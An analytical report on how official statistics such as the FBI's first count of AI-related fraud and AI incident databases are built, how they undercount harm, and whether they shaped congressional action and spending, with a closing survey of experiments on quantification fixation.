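# How official statistics shape which AI risks organisations and governments invest in

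## How a harm becomes a number, and how a number can reach a budget

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now play a part in many kinds of harm, including fraud with cloned voices, crashes of driverless cars, break-ins to computer networks, and chatbot conversations that go badly for a person in distress. Government bodies publish figures for a few of these harms. The FBI, for instance, now counts complaints about AI-related fraud. Many others, such as a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot, have no comparable figure. Officials and managers who have to divide a limited budget therefore see some risks as numbers and the rest as descriptions. The risks with numbers may get more investment, meaning money, staff or the attention of senior people, but that has to be tested against evidence. A figure can prompt a decision, but it can also be published after the decision or have no effect.

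An official statistic is a figure published by a government body or under its authority. It can be an administrative count, which is the total of the cases that reached an agency, such as complaints or compulsory forms. It can also be a survey estimate, which is made by asking a sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they reported it, and scaling up the answers. Either kind can become a headline number, the one figure from a long document that journalists, politicians and officials repeat, and either can be an undercount, a total below the true number of cases.

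### Six filters

The size of the undercount depends on what happens between a harm and its entry in the record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm passes through before it reaches a public database of AI incidents (events in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm). The table applies these filters to 10,000 harms, using hypothetical pass rates. Each rate applies to the harms remaining in the row above.

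| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs in a form that someone can notice | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI caused or assisted it | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 0.8 | 1,600 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 0.5 | 800 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 400 |
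| Definition | The report fits the database's scope | 0.5 | 200 |

Two hundred harms out of 10,000 end up on record. If fraud victims and police officers got better at recognising cloned voices, and the attribution rate rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the record would hold 400 cases. Anyone reading the database would see harm double, even though the same number of people had suffered it. Smaller changes also compound. If all six rates rose by a quarter, the count would go from 200 to about 760.

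Harms pass through much the same filters to reach an administrative count, with the agency's form in place of the database. Adding a question about AI to the form can raise attribution overnight. A survey avoids the middle filters because respondents need not have complained to anyone, but it still depends on detection and attribution. For example, respondents cannot report that a voice on the phone was synthetic if they never learned this.

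The filters also let some harms through more easily than others. Mengesha and colleagues think the harm most likely to get through is something like a shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. They consider a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country to be among the least likely. No single claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, raises the same concern about emotional dependency and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a reportable event. Every incident in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none directly from a child.

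### The two general databases

Most general counts of AI incidents come from one of two sources. The first is the AI Incident Database, where volunteers send in reports, mainly news articles, and human editors decide what counts as a separate incident. The second is a software-based monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else.

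The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on much the same news, but when Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218, along with 5,312 hazards. Part of the gap arises because the OECD's software processes four days of news at a time, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may enter as a new incident. Some entries are stories about a trend rather than a single event.

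The AI Incident Database has the opposite weakness, because its count depends on who is looking for incidents. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Its editor, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026. There were 109 in the next three months, when Atherton was searching Balkan news outlets for incidents that the database had missed. There were 148 in the three months to July, including a concentrated batch of reporting from Kosovo and a number of older cases. Some of that 36 per cent rise over the previous quarter plainly came from the database capturing a larger share of incidents.

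Public attention can also raise or lower the totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, notes that more interest in AI brings more incident reports, while growing familiarity may reduce coverage of individual incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with what companies disclose to investors, adds that reliance on the press over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. The OECD also changed its method, and its notes on the monitor's data describe a separate procedure for the period before November 2024, so comparisons across that date need care.

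Neither source provides official statistics. A private organisation runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD asks readers not to report its monitor's content as the official views of the OECD or its members. Other publications still draw on the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes its totals as a worldwide yearly series, with a warning that the figures for past years keep changing. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the 2026 *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's classification of the same entries.

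Sometimes a phrase is enough to attract press coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and credited the finding to a "study".

### Reporting, exposure and harm per use

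Even a database with perfect editors would leave a problem of interpretation. The number of recorded harms is the product of three quantities:

recorded harms = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record

Exposure is the number of people, uses or miles that could have led to the harm. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, such as harm per use. If a count triples, the technology may have become three times as dangerous, three times as many people may be using it, or three times as many victims may be coming forward. Limits on deployment make sense if use has grown, and changes to the product make sense if the technology has become more dangerous. If only reporting has changed, there may be nothing new to respond to.

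California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report every collision to the state within ten days, so its records can be used to check how well the AI Incident Database tracks collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they moved together exactly and 0 that they had no linear relation. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant match. Some mismatch is to be expected because newspapers ignore minor collisions, but the database alone would have told a reader very little about when collisions were rising.

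Accounting for mileage changed the result again. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly incident count was flat, while the number of incidents per million miles drifted down. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. It is better evidence that the raw count could not have shown whether they did.

### Two entries that made a hundred thousand harms

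Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three quantities for chatbots and self-harm. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many each year the chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated a range of harms for each, because one entry can describe a single death or hundreds of cases. For 2024 it found two matches, both individual suicides, giving a harm count of two. For 2025 it found twelve, with an estimated harm count of 10,014 to 110,025.

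Six of the twelve entries concern individual people. Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three describe patterns: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the platform Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. Almost all of the jump comes from the OpenAI statement and the assessment of personas. The two totals end in 14 and 25 rather than in round numbers, which suggests that the other ten entries together contributed a couple of dozen harms at most.

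So the range mostly reflects how software turned two general statements into numbers of cases. One of those statements existed only because a company chose to publish it. Google had released no such data for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, and a company that doesn't publish such data adds nothing to the count. The OECD monitor's figures were distorted in a different way. It found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but these fell to one and three respectively once the researchers had removed duplicates and stories about trends.

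To get a better answer, Mengesha and colleagues used data on chatbot usage instead of the databases. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had also published how often its models responded to difficult conversations as it wanted. The researchers applied these figures to the estimated number of US users of all the main chatbots.

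| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Assessed harm count from those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response (harm) | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share of conversations with an undesired response | about 60% | about 33% |

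Harm rose sharply in the database. In the estimate, it grew by about two thirds while exposure tripled, so each conversation became less likely to go wrong. However, the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots resemble OpenAI's, and they did not separate teenagers, who figure in most of the prominent deaths, from everyone else. Their own model gave only a 59 per cent probability that exposure rose while harm per use fell, and a 32 per cent probability that the evidence cannot settle the trend. A falling rate is also little comfort if there are some 1.6 million more bad conversations in a year.

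A minister or company board could have seen any of these figures, but which one they saw would depend less on its quality than on who presented it to them.

### Notice, priority, allocation

At least three steps separate publishing a figure from spending money on the problem it measures. People with influence have to notice the problem, they have to give it priority over other problems that compete for their time, and someone with the authority has to allocate money or staff. A figure can help with one step but not the next.

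The best-known account of the early steps comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his account of policy-making as three streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that people inside and outside government develop, and the political situation. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a brief chance to join the three. Joining them usually takes a "policy entrepreneur", a person who invests time and resources in getting a favoured proposal adopted. On this account, a proposal may have existed for years before a suitable number appears.

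*Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) sets out Kingdon's three ways in which officials learn of a problem: indicators, which are routine measurements that can signal a need for action; focusing events, which are accidents or crises that illustrate a problem; and feedback from existing programmes. None of these is sufficient. Kingdon distinguished a condition, which people may simply live with, from a problem, which they believe they should do something about, and somebody has to interpret a number before people see it as a problem. Knaggård calls such people knowledge brokers and finds, from the history of Swedish climate policy, that their success depended on persistence and access to policy-makers. The meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had close ties to the Social Democratic government, had both. An AI fraud figure from a police agency with regular access to legislators starts with an advantage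 over an equally good estimate from a university.

Kingdon thought that numbers carry special weight. "The countable problem sometimes acquires a power of its own", he wrote, and one of the officials he interviewed remarked that it helps for a problem to be countable. But a focusing event can have the same effect without a count. When one of Uber's test vehicles killed a person in 2018, the company suspended its autonomous driving at once and several states opened investigations, without needing a series of annual death figures. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions, however, that many sudden, harmful events never become focusing events, and that the route from such an event to a change in policy is complex.

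*The policy agenda effects of problem indicators* (Kristensen, Mortensen and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of the claim about indicators. It matched more than 220,000 parliamentary questions from seven countries between 1960 and 2015 to 17 indicators, including unemployment, crime and carbon dioxide emissions. A subject took up a larger share of questions when its indicator worsened, but its share changed little when the indicator improved. Members of parliament also asked more about a problem when their country compared badly with the others. The effects are modest. A typical difference in unemployment was associated with a rise of 0.18 percentage points in the subject's share of all questions, about a tenth of the average subject's share of 1.88 per cent.

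The study has a large gap when applied to AI risks. Its method required an established indicator for each of the 17 problems, so the results show that attention follows movements in a figure, but they cannot show whether a problem with a figure gets more attention than one without. The indicators came from bodies such as the OECD and the World Bank, and politicians seldom dispute them, whereas the definition of an AI incident is still contested. Asking a question in parliament also takes little effort, and it shows only that a politician has noticed a problem.

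*Information Matters…Sometimes* (DeLeo, 2017) examines whether American politicians passed laws in response to counts of influenza and Ebola cases. Counts that rose sharply, as with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, drew attention almost at once but led to few new national laws, because there was no time to assemble proposals and coalitions. Slowly rising counts were mostly ignored, but when they did draw attention, legislation was more likely. The small avian flu outbreaks of 2004 to 2007, for example, led Congress to pass important laws on pandemic preparedness. These are only a handful of cases from a field where people rarely contest the numbers, as DeLeo concedes, but they suggest that a dramatic first figure for AI harm could dominate the news for a month without changing budgets.

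### Four questions for each case

There is less evidence on how statistics affect budget allocation. Neither the parliamentary study nor DeLeo's cases follow a figure into a budget line, so tracing that link requires reconstructing what happened in particular episodes. Four questions are the most useful for this.

1. What did the publisher count? Complaints, survey answers, deaths and news reports pass different filters, and a headline number seldom comes with a description of them.

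2. What did people know at the time to be wrong with the count? A publisher's own warning that its figure is too low is useful evidence here. If money followed anyway, accuracy cannot have been what decision-makers were waiting for.

3. What did governments or companies decide afterwards? A speech, a new law, a hiring plan and an appropriation are different outcomes, and only some of them commit resources.

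4. Was the decision already under way? Draft bills, budget requests and pilot schemes carry dates. If they are older than the figure, the figure may have helped to justify the spending or speed it up, but it did not start it. The influence may even have run the other way, with an agency beginning to count a harm because it had already decided that the harm mattered.

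## The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

In April 2026 the FBI published its first national figures on AI-related internet crime. The figures come from its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which has taken reports of online crime from the public and businesses since 2000. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related" in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. They made up 2.2 per cent of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received that year and 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

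The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of almost $40,000, about twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints but reported 39 per cent of the losses. The FBI's tables for older victims mark the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024, so it is unknown whether any of this is getting worse.

### How a complaint gets the label

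Each complaint can have only one crime type, such as investment fraud or extortion. "AI Related" is a descriptor, an extra label for the tool or medium involved, like the one for cryptocurrency. AI is therefore missing from the list of the ten costliest crime types in the FBI's brochure for the public. With $893 million in losses, it would come sixth, between romance fraud and the impersonation of government officials.

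In an appendix to the annual report, the FBI defines the label to mean that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". According to a second appendix, IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply details such as the crime type. The label therefore depends on what a victim writes in the complaint. The definition does not require anyone to examine the phone call, video or email for signs that a machine produced it.

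Some victims of AI-assisted fraud will therefore go without the label, because they never suspected AI. The definition also admits cases in which the criminals may have used no AI. Ben Winters, who directs work on AI at the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, described one common kind in written testimony to a Senate committee (Winters, 2026), in which fraudsters attract investors by claiming that an AI system will trade cryptocurrency for them and make improbable profits. A victim who repeats that claim in a complaint has referred to AI, whether or not the system existed.

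### The 8,868 complaints without a crime type

The FBI also breaks the AI-related complaints down by crime type, but the rows of that table add up to only 13,496. The other 8,868 complaints, 40 per cent of the total, are not included in any row.

The likeliest explanation for the shortfall is that many complaints never receive a crime type, perhaps because they contain too little detail for an analyst to classify them. The FBI does not confirm this, and it is hard to reconcile with the FBI's rule that a descriptor becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type. Double counting would make the rows add up to more than the total, not less, and unusual crimes already have a row, "Other", with 504 complaints. The FBI's main table has a similar shortfall, with rows that add up to 768,452 and leave out 240,145 complaints, or 24 per cent.

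The FBI report also gives two counts of the overlap between AI and cryptocurrency complaints. The AI section lists 7,623 complaints and $659 million in losses, while the cryptocurrency section lists 8,712 complaints and $742 million. This discrepancy fits the same explanation. If the AI section's tables leave out complaints without a crime type, the extra 1,089 complaints and $83 million would be among those left out, whose losses total about $95 million.

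The crime types listed account for 89 per cent of the AI-related losses but a much smaller share of the complaints, so comparing them by dollars lost is safer than comparing them by number of complaints.

### What the victims could not see

| Crime type | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
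| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% | 2.2% |

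These shares probably understate how often criminals use AI. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a chief executive or a supplier and persuades staff to send a payment. The FBI points out that chatbots can quickly write such emails. A finance clerk who receives a fluent message cannot tell that software wrote it, and so has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. If AI had helped with even a tenth of the losses from this crime, the AI-related losses would be $305 million, ten times the amount recorded as AI-related.

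The contrast is starker for phishing, in which criminals send messages posing as a trusted organisation. IC3 received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, of which 803 (0.4 per cent) mentioned AI. *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), a report by the staff of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, puts the share of phishing emails made with AI at over 82 per cent. That estimate comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training and gains from alarm about phishing, and it covers emails sent rather than crimes reported. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the true share cannot be close to 0.4 per cent.

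The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because some of the $8 billion must have gone to criminals who used ordinary scripts, stolen photographs and call-centre workers, and the FBI has no estimate of how much.

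The FBI's $893 million figure is a rough total of losses from complaints that mention AI, and it could be too high for investment fraud while being far too low for everything else. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* called it "a floor, not a ceiling", which would be right if every labelled case had involved AI. Investment fraud makes up $632 million, or 71 per cent, of the labelled losses, and it is the category in which fraudsters are most likely to have advertised AI without using it. The FBI describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos of celebrities, but it puts the losses from all investment clubs, with or without AI, at about $160 million, so they can explain at most about a quarter of the investment fraud losses. The true total is still very probably higher than $893 million, because business email compromise and phishing alone could involve so much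 unrecognised AI use.

### Why multiplying by seven does not help

Researchers usually correct fraud figures for under-reporting by estimating what share of victims report and scaling up. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency, in which about 14 per cent of fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. That gives a multiplier of about 7.1, which raises reported losses of $20.877 billion to $148.2 billion. Some studies find that only 4 or 5 per cent of victims report, which implies a multiplier of 20 to 25. Winters told the Senate committee that the true cost of scams was between 7 and 25 times the reported $21 billion.

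Winters was talking about all scams. But the federation's update also applies 7.1 to the AI figure, which produces $6.3 billion, and a multiplier of 25 would produce about $22 billion. Neither number follows from the evidence, because the multiplier corrects for only one of the reasons why a loss is missing. To enter the AI count, a loss has to reach the FBI, and the victim also has to have recognised and mentioned AI. Some losses also enter without AI having played a part in the deception. So:

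true AI-assisted losses = (labelled losses − losses where AI was only the bait) ÷ (share reported × share recognised)

The survey gives a value for the share reported. The share recognised makes a large difference, but neither the FBI nor the federation has a value for it. The table below keeps the federation's multiplier of 7.1 and varies the other two quantities. The shares are illustrative.

| Share of reported AI-assisted losses where the victim mentions AI | Estimate if AI was involved in every labelled loss | Estimate if AI was only the bait in half the labelled investment losses |
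|---|---|---|
| All | $6.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Half | $12.7 billion | $8.2 billion |
| A quarter | $25.4 billion | $16.4 billion |
| A tenth | $63.4 billion | $41.0 billion |

The $6.3 billion figure is correct only if every victim who reported an AI-assisted fraud knew that AI was involved, and every case labelled as AI-related really used AI. The FBI's own comments contradict the first condition. The range of $6 billion to $22 billion leaves out what may be the largest source of error, so it is not a full margin of error.

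The multiplier has weaknesses even for scams in general. The federation applies the 14 per cent, a share of victims, to dollars. If people who lose $100,000 are more likely to report than people who lose $200, the result is too high. Victims who told only the local police have the opposite effect, because the survey counts them as having reported but they may never appear in the FBI's records. The survey dates from 2017, and it covered consumers, while IC3's total includes losses by companies.

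Estimates from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, differ again. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports the agency's estimate that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. The federation's first edition puts the losses consumers reported to the FTC that year at $12.5 billion, so the estimate is nearly 16 times the reported figure. For older adults, the Senate staff report cites the FTC's upper estimate of $81.5 billion against $2.4 billion reported. That ratio of 34 is well outside the range Winters gave.

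Bank records suggest that much fraud is never reported to the FBI. In testimony for the American Bankers Association, Benda (2026) cites a survey of 14 large banks that identified an average of 26,196 bank-impersonation scams each in 2025, or about 367,000 in total. IC3 received roughly 4,700 complaints about account takeover, the heading under which it warns of criminals who pose as bank support staff. The two categories don't match exactly, and the banks may have counted failed attempts, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

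An error in a press release made the AI figure look even larger. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), which announced the update, states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The total already includes the complaints with the AI label, so the $6.3 billion is not additional.

### The British count

The City of London Police, the lead British police force for fraud, also counts AI-linked fraud reports. Its count rose from 193 to 956, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The table compares the higher British figures with the American ones, assuming both cover one year and converting at about $1.30 to the pound.

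| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related reports | 22,364 | 956 |
| Reported losses | $893 million | £9.6 million (about $12.5 million) |
| Population | 342 million | 69 million |
| Reports per million people | 65 | 14 |
| Losses per person | $2.61 | 14p (about 18 cents) |
| Average loss per report | about $39,900 | about £10,000 ($13,000) |

Americans reported AI-related fraud nearly five times as often per head, and each report involved about three times as much money, so reported losses per head were about fourteen times as high. Americans are very unlikely to actually suffer fourteen times as much AI-assisted fraud, because the same tools and many of the same criminal groups can reach people in both countries.

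Differences in scope probably explain part of the gap. IC3 takes complaints about any internet crime, so its AI count includes 1,764 cases of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking, while the British police figure covers fraud. The American count also includes 8,868 complaints without a crime type. Excluding these three groups reduces the American rate from 65 per million people to 32, which is still more than twice the British rate. Victims in Scotland normally report to Police Scotland instead of the national fraud service, but excluding the Scottish population raises the British rate only to about 15.

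Investment fraud accounts for most of the difference in average losses. The 4,356 American investment complaints labelled as AI-related averaged about $145,000 each. Other AI-related complaints averaged about $14,500, close to the British $13,000. The FBI's definition may include fake AI trading schemes that the British police leave out, and large cryptocurrency frauds may also affect Americans more. Without investment fraud, American losses fall to 76 cents per head, about four times the British figure.

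The growth in the British count is as hard to interpret as the American total. Reports increased fivefold and losses eightfold, but officers and victims were also learning to recognise deepfakes and cloned voices during that period. The FBI's second annual AI count will have the same problem. It would probably rise even if criminals used AI no more than before, because millions of people learned from the first report and its publicity that AI was worth mentioning when reporting fraud.

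### How Congress used the figure

The figure reached Congress within weeks. On 16 April, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to four companies that sell voice-cloning software: ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reports that Hassan cited the FBI's $893 million figure. She asked whether the companies check that people have agreed to have their voices cloned, whether they watermark the audio, how many users they have caught breaking the rules, and whether they tell the police.

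The figure fits that purpose poorly. Voice cloning is best known for its use in distress scams, in which criminals imitate a relative in trouble, but the FBI attributes just over $5 million of the $893 million to these scams. Cloned voices also play some part in business email compromise and fake celebrity endorsements, but the FBI does not separate them out. The $893 million helped to show that the matter was urgent, but Hassan probably based her questions more on other evidence. In the letters, she mentioned scam calls in New Hampshire, her own state, in 2024 and 2025. Biometric Update notes that the letters closely follow recommendations made in March 2025 by the non-profit Consumer Reports, which had found that most of the voice-cloning products it assessed lacked meaningful safeguards.

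On 29 July the Senate Special Committee on Aging held a hearing on AI and fraud against older people. According to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026), the committee's chairman, Rick Scott, opened it by citing the $7.7 billion that Americans over 60 lost to scams in 2025. That is IC3's total for older people, and less than 5 per cent of it is labelled as AI-related, so most of it isn't known to involve AI. The witness list for the committee's *The AI Deception Machine* names a fraud victim, a doctor, a banker, a lawyer and Winters, but nobody from the FBI who could have explained the difference between the total and the AI-labelled losses.

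The committee's staff report, published the same day, does use the AI figure, describing the $893 million as "tied to AI-enabled scams". That is a stronger claim than the FBI's definition supports, since a complaint needs only to refer to AI to be counted. Such changes in wording are common. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes AI as "costing Americans nearly $893 million". Biometric Update wrongly reported that losses among the over-60s had risen by 37 per cent, which was the rise in complaints. Losses had risen by 59 per cent.

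### What Congress had already begun

Senators had been working on AI fraud for more than two years before the FBI counted it. In November 2023 the Aging Committee heard testimony from a Washington policy analyst (Romanoff, 2023, *Testimony on Modern Scams*). A Senate Commerce subcommittee then held a hearing, published as *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). In August 2025 Scott held another hearing at a sheriff's office in Florida, where witnesses described how AI had made scams harder for older people to spot (The Washington Times, 2025).

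The bills that address AI fraud most directly also predate the FBI's count. Members of Congress introduced the AI Scam Prevention Act in December 2025 and the AI Fraud Accountability Act in March 2026. The second would make it a federal crime to defraud someone using a digital impersonation, punishable by up to three years in prison. It would also let the FTC enforce the ban, and it would require the government to form a working group on detecting fakes. The sponsors must have relied on cases, testimony and older fraud statistics, because the AI figure did not exist when they drafted the bills.

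The Aging Committee's staff wrote that their recommendations build on "already-introduced legislation". The Senate numbers its bills in order of introduction, and the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which dates from March, is number 3982. Three of the five fraud bills that the staff recommended have lower numbers and are therefore older than the FBI's figure: a national strategy against scams (3355), the GUARD Act on police training and technology (2544), and a tax deduction for victims of theft (1773). The NO FAKES Act of 2026, on unauthorised digital replicas of people, has a higher number (4591), but it revives a proposal from 2024.

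Scott and Hassan introduced the ReportScams.gov Act (4782) after the figure came out. Victims now have to choose among several agencies when they report a scam. The bill would create one federal website for reports and order a federal action plan. According to the staff report, the site would produce a single federal dataset and help to identify trends. Another late bill, the Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act (4916), would fund a study of how AI affects older people. The FBI's figure may not have prompted either bill, and neither depends on it. If it did lead to new proposals, they were largely for collecting better information.

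The FBI was concerned about AI fraud before it began counting it, and that concern led to the AI label. In December 2024 it published a warning about criminals' use of generative AI, and in September 2025 it and the American Bankers Association's charitable foundation published a guide to spotting deepfake scams.

### Money and staff

As of early December 2026, no federal appropriation or hiring plan is known to have cited the $893 million. The measure that came closest to committing resources was a bill the House of Representatives passed on 15 September. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bill to Give Local Police More Tools* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as giving state and local police more resources to investigate financial scams against older people. The GUARD Act, an older Senate bill with a similar aim, would let existing federal grants pay for police training in elder fraud and for tools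 that trace stolen cryptocurrency.

The staff report supports the GUARD Act with results from an FBI programme instead of the AI count. In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, FBI staff search IC3 complaints for signs that someone is in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam, and then contact the victim. By the end of 2025 they had notified more than 8,100 victims, 77 per cent of whom had not known they were being deceived, and the FBI estimates that this saved $511 million. Kingdon would have called this feedback from an existing programme. It gives legislators an indication of what a given effort achieves, which the AI total cannot. It also shows that complaints can direct staff time without first being compiled into a published statistic, because the investigators worked from individual records.

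The lack of new money is less revealing than it seems. The FBI published its figure in April 2026, less than six months before the 2027 federal financial year began on 1 October, and agencies start preparing their budget requests more than a year ahead. The figure could hardly have shaped the 2027 budget from the start, although Congress could have added funds later.

A longer series of fraud statistics is a better test, and it suggests the opposite. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that losses recorded by the FTC have grown in each of the past six years and have risen by nearly 430 per cent since 2020. In March 2026 the Consumer Federation of America accused the Trump administration of having cut investment in the FTC by 10 per cent and in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders, by more than half. The federation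 campaigns against those cuts, but if its figures are right, the FTC's funding was cut while the fraud losses it recorded rose steeply.

By the autumn the AI figure had also become less prominent in the news. *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (ABC News, 2026) describes a congressional investigation that reported in October that the federal response to scams remained fragmented. Schneid's (2026) article on the same investigation for *Time*, *Americans Lost Nearly $18 Billion Last Year to Cyberscams*, used the FBI's total for all online fraud, about twenty times the AI figure, in its headline.

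## Experiments on choices where only some things have numbers

Nobody can observe how senators would have behaved in 2026 without the FBI's $893 million figure, but psychologists can test how numbers affect choices on a small scale. They give two groups the same choice and the same information, but one group sees part of it as a number and the other sees that part as words or a picture. If the groups choose differently, the format caused the difference.

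In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments, eight in the main paper with 9,303 participants and 13 in a supplement with 13,936. They preregistered all of them, committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting the data. Participants typically chose between two hotels, charities or job candidates, each better in one respect and worse in another. The experimenters gave one quality as a number for both options and the other as words, icons or a bar graph, choosing at random which quality got the number. People shifted towards whichever option was better on the numbered quality, a pattern the paper calls "quantification fixation". The pattern appeared in 20 of the experiments, and the other one tested a possible explanation.

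### A promotion and a park

In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined they were managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. The first had a 95 per cent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 per cent chance of staying with the company. The second had an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a 90 per cent chance of staying. Some participants saw both chances as percentages, some saw both as phrases, and the rest saw one as a percentage and the other as a phrase. The instructions defined every phrase ("almost certain" meant 95 per cent), so every group had the same information.

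| What participants saw as a percentage | Share who promoted the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Neither quality | 32.7% |
| Both qualities | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The two groups that saw both qualities in the same format made similar choices, with no statistically significant difference between them. Mixing the formats raised or lowered support for the engineer who was likely to advance. That support was twice as high when only the chance of advancing was a percentage as when only the chance of staying was. Still, a majority in every group preferred the engineer who was likely to stay. The format changed the choice of perhaps one participant in five, which could decide a close vote but not a lopsided one.

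In another experiment, closer to a public budget, Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to imagine that their city let residents vote on how to spend part of its money. Two proposals would each build a park in a neighbourhood without one. The first scored 75 out of 100 for benefit to the community and 25 for efficiency, and the second scored the reverse. One score appeared as a number and the other as a bar graph. Half the participants saw round numbers, and the other half saw the same values as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92.

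| Share choosing the park with the greater benefit | Benefit shown as a number | Efficiency shown as a number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 84.1% | 75.0% | +9.1 points |
| Awkward fractions | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 points |

The paper describes the effect as weaker with awkward fractions, but in this experiment it changed direction. In a repeat with scores of 75 and 90, awkward fractions cut the effect from about 34 points to 25, according to *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"*. So making numbers harder to read reduces their influence, but the size of the reduction varies a lot from one set of scores to the next. Headline numbers from governments, usually a single total in dollars or deaths, are about as easy to read as numbers get.

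### Why the format matters

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to "comparison fluency", the ease with which people can judge a difference. Subtracting 25 from 75 is easier than working out how much better "highly likely" is than "likely", and people seem to give less weight to qualities that are harder to compare.

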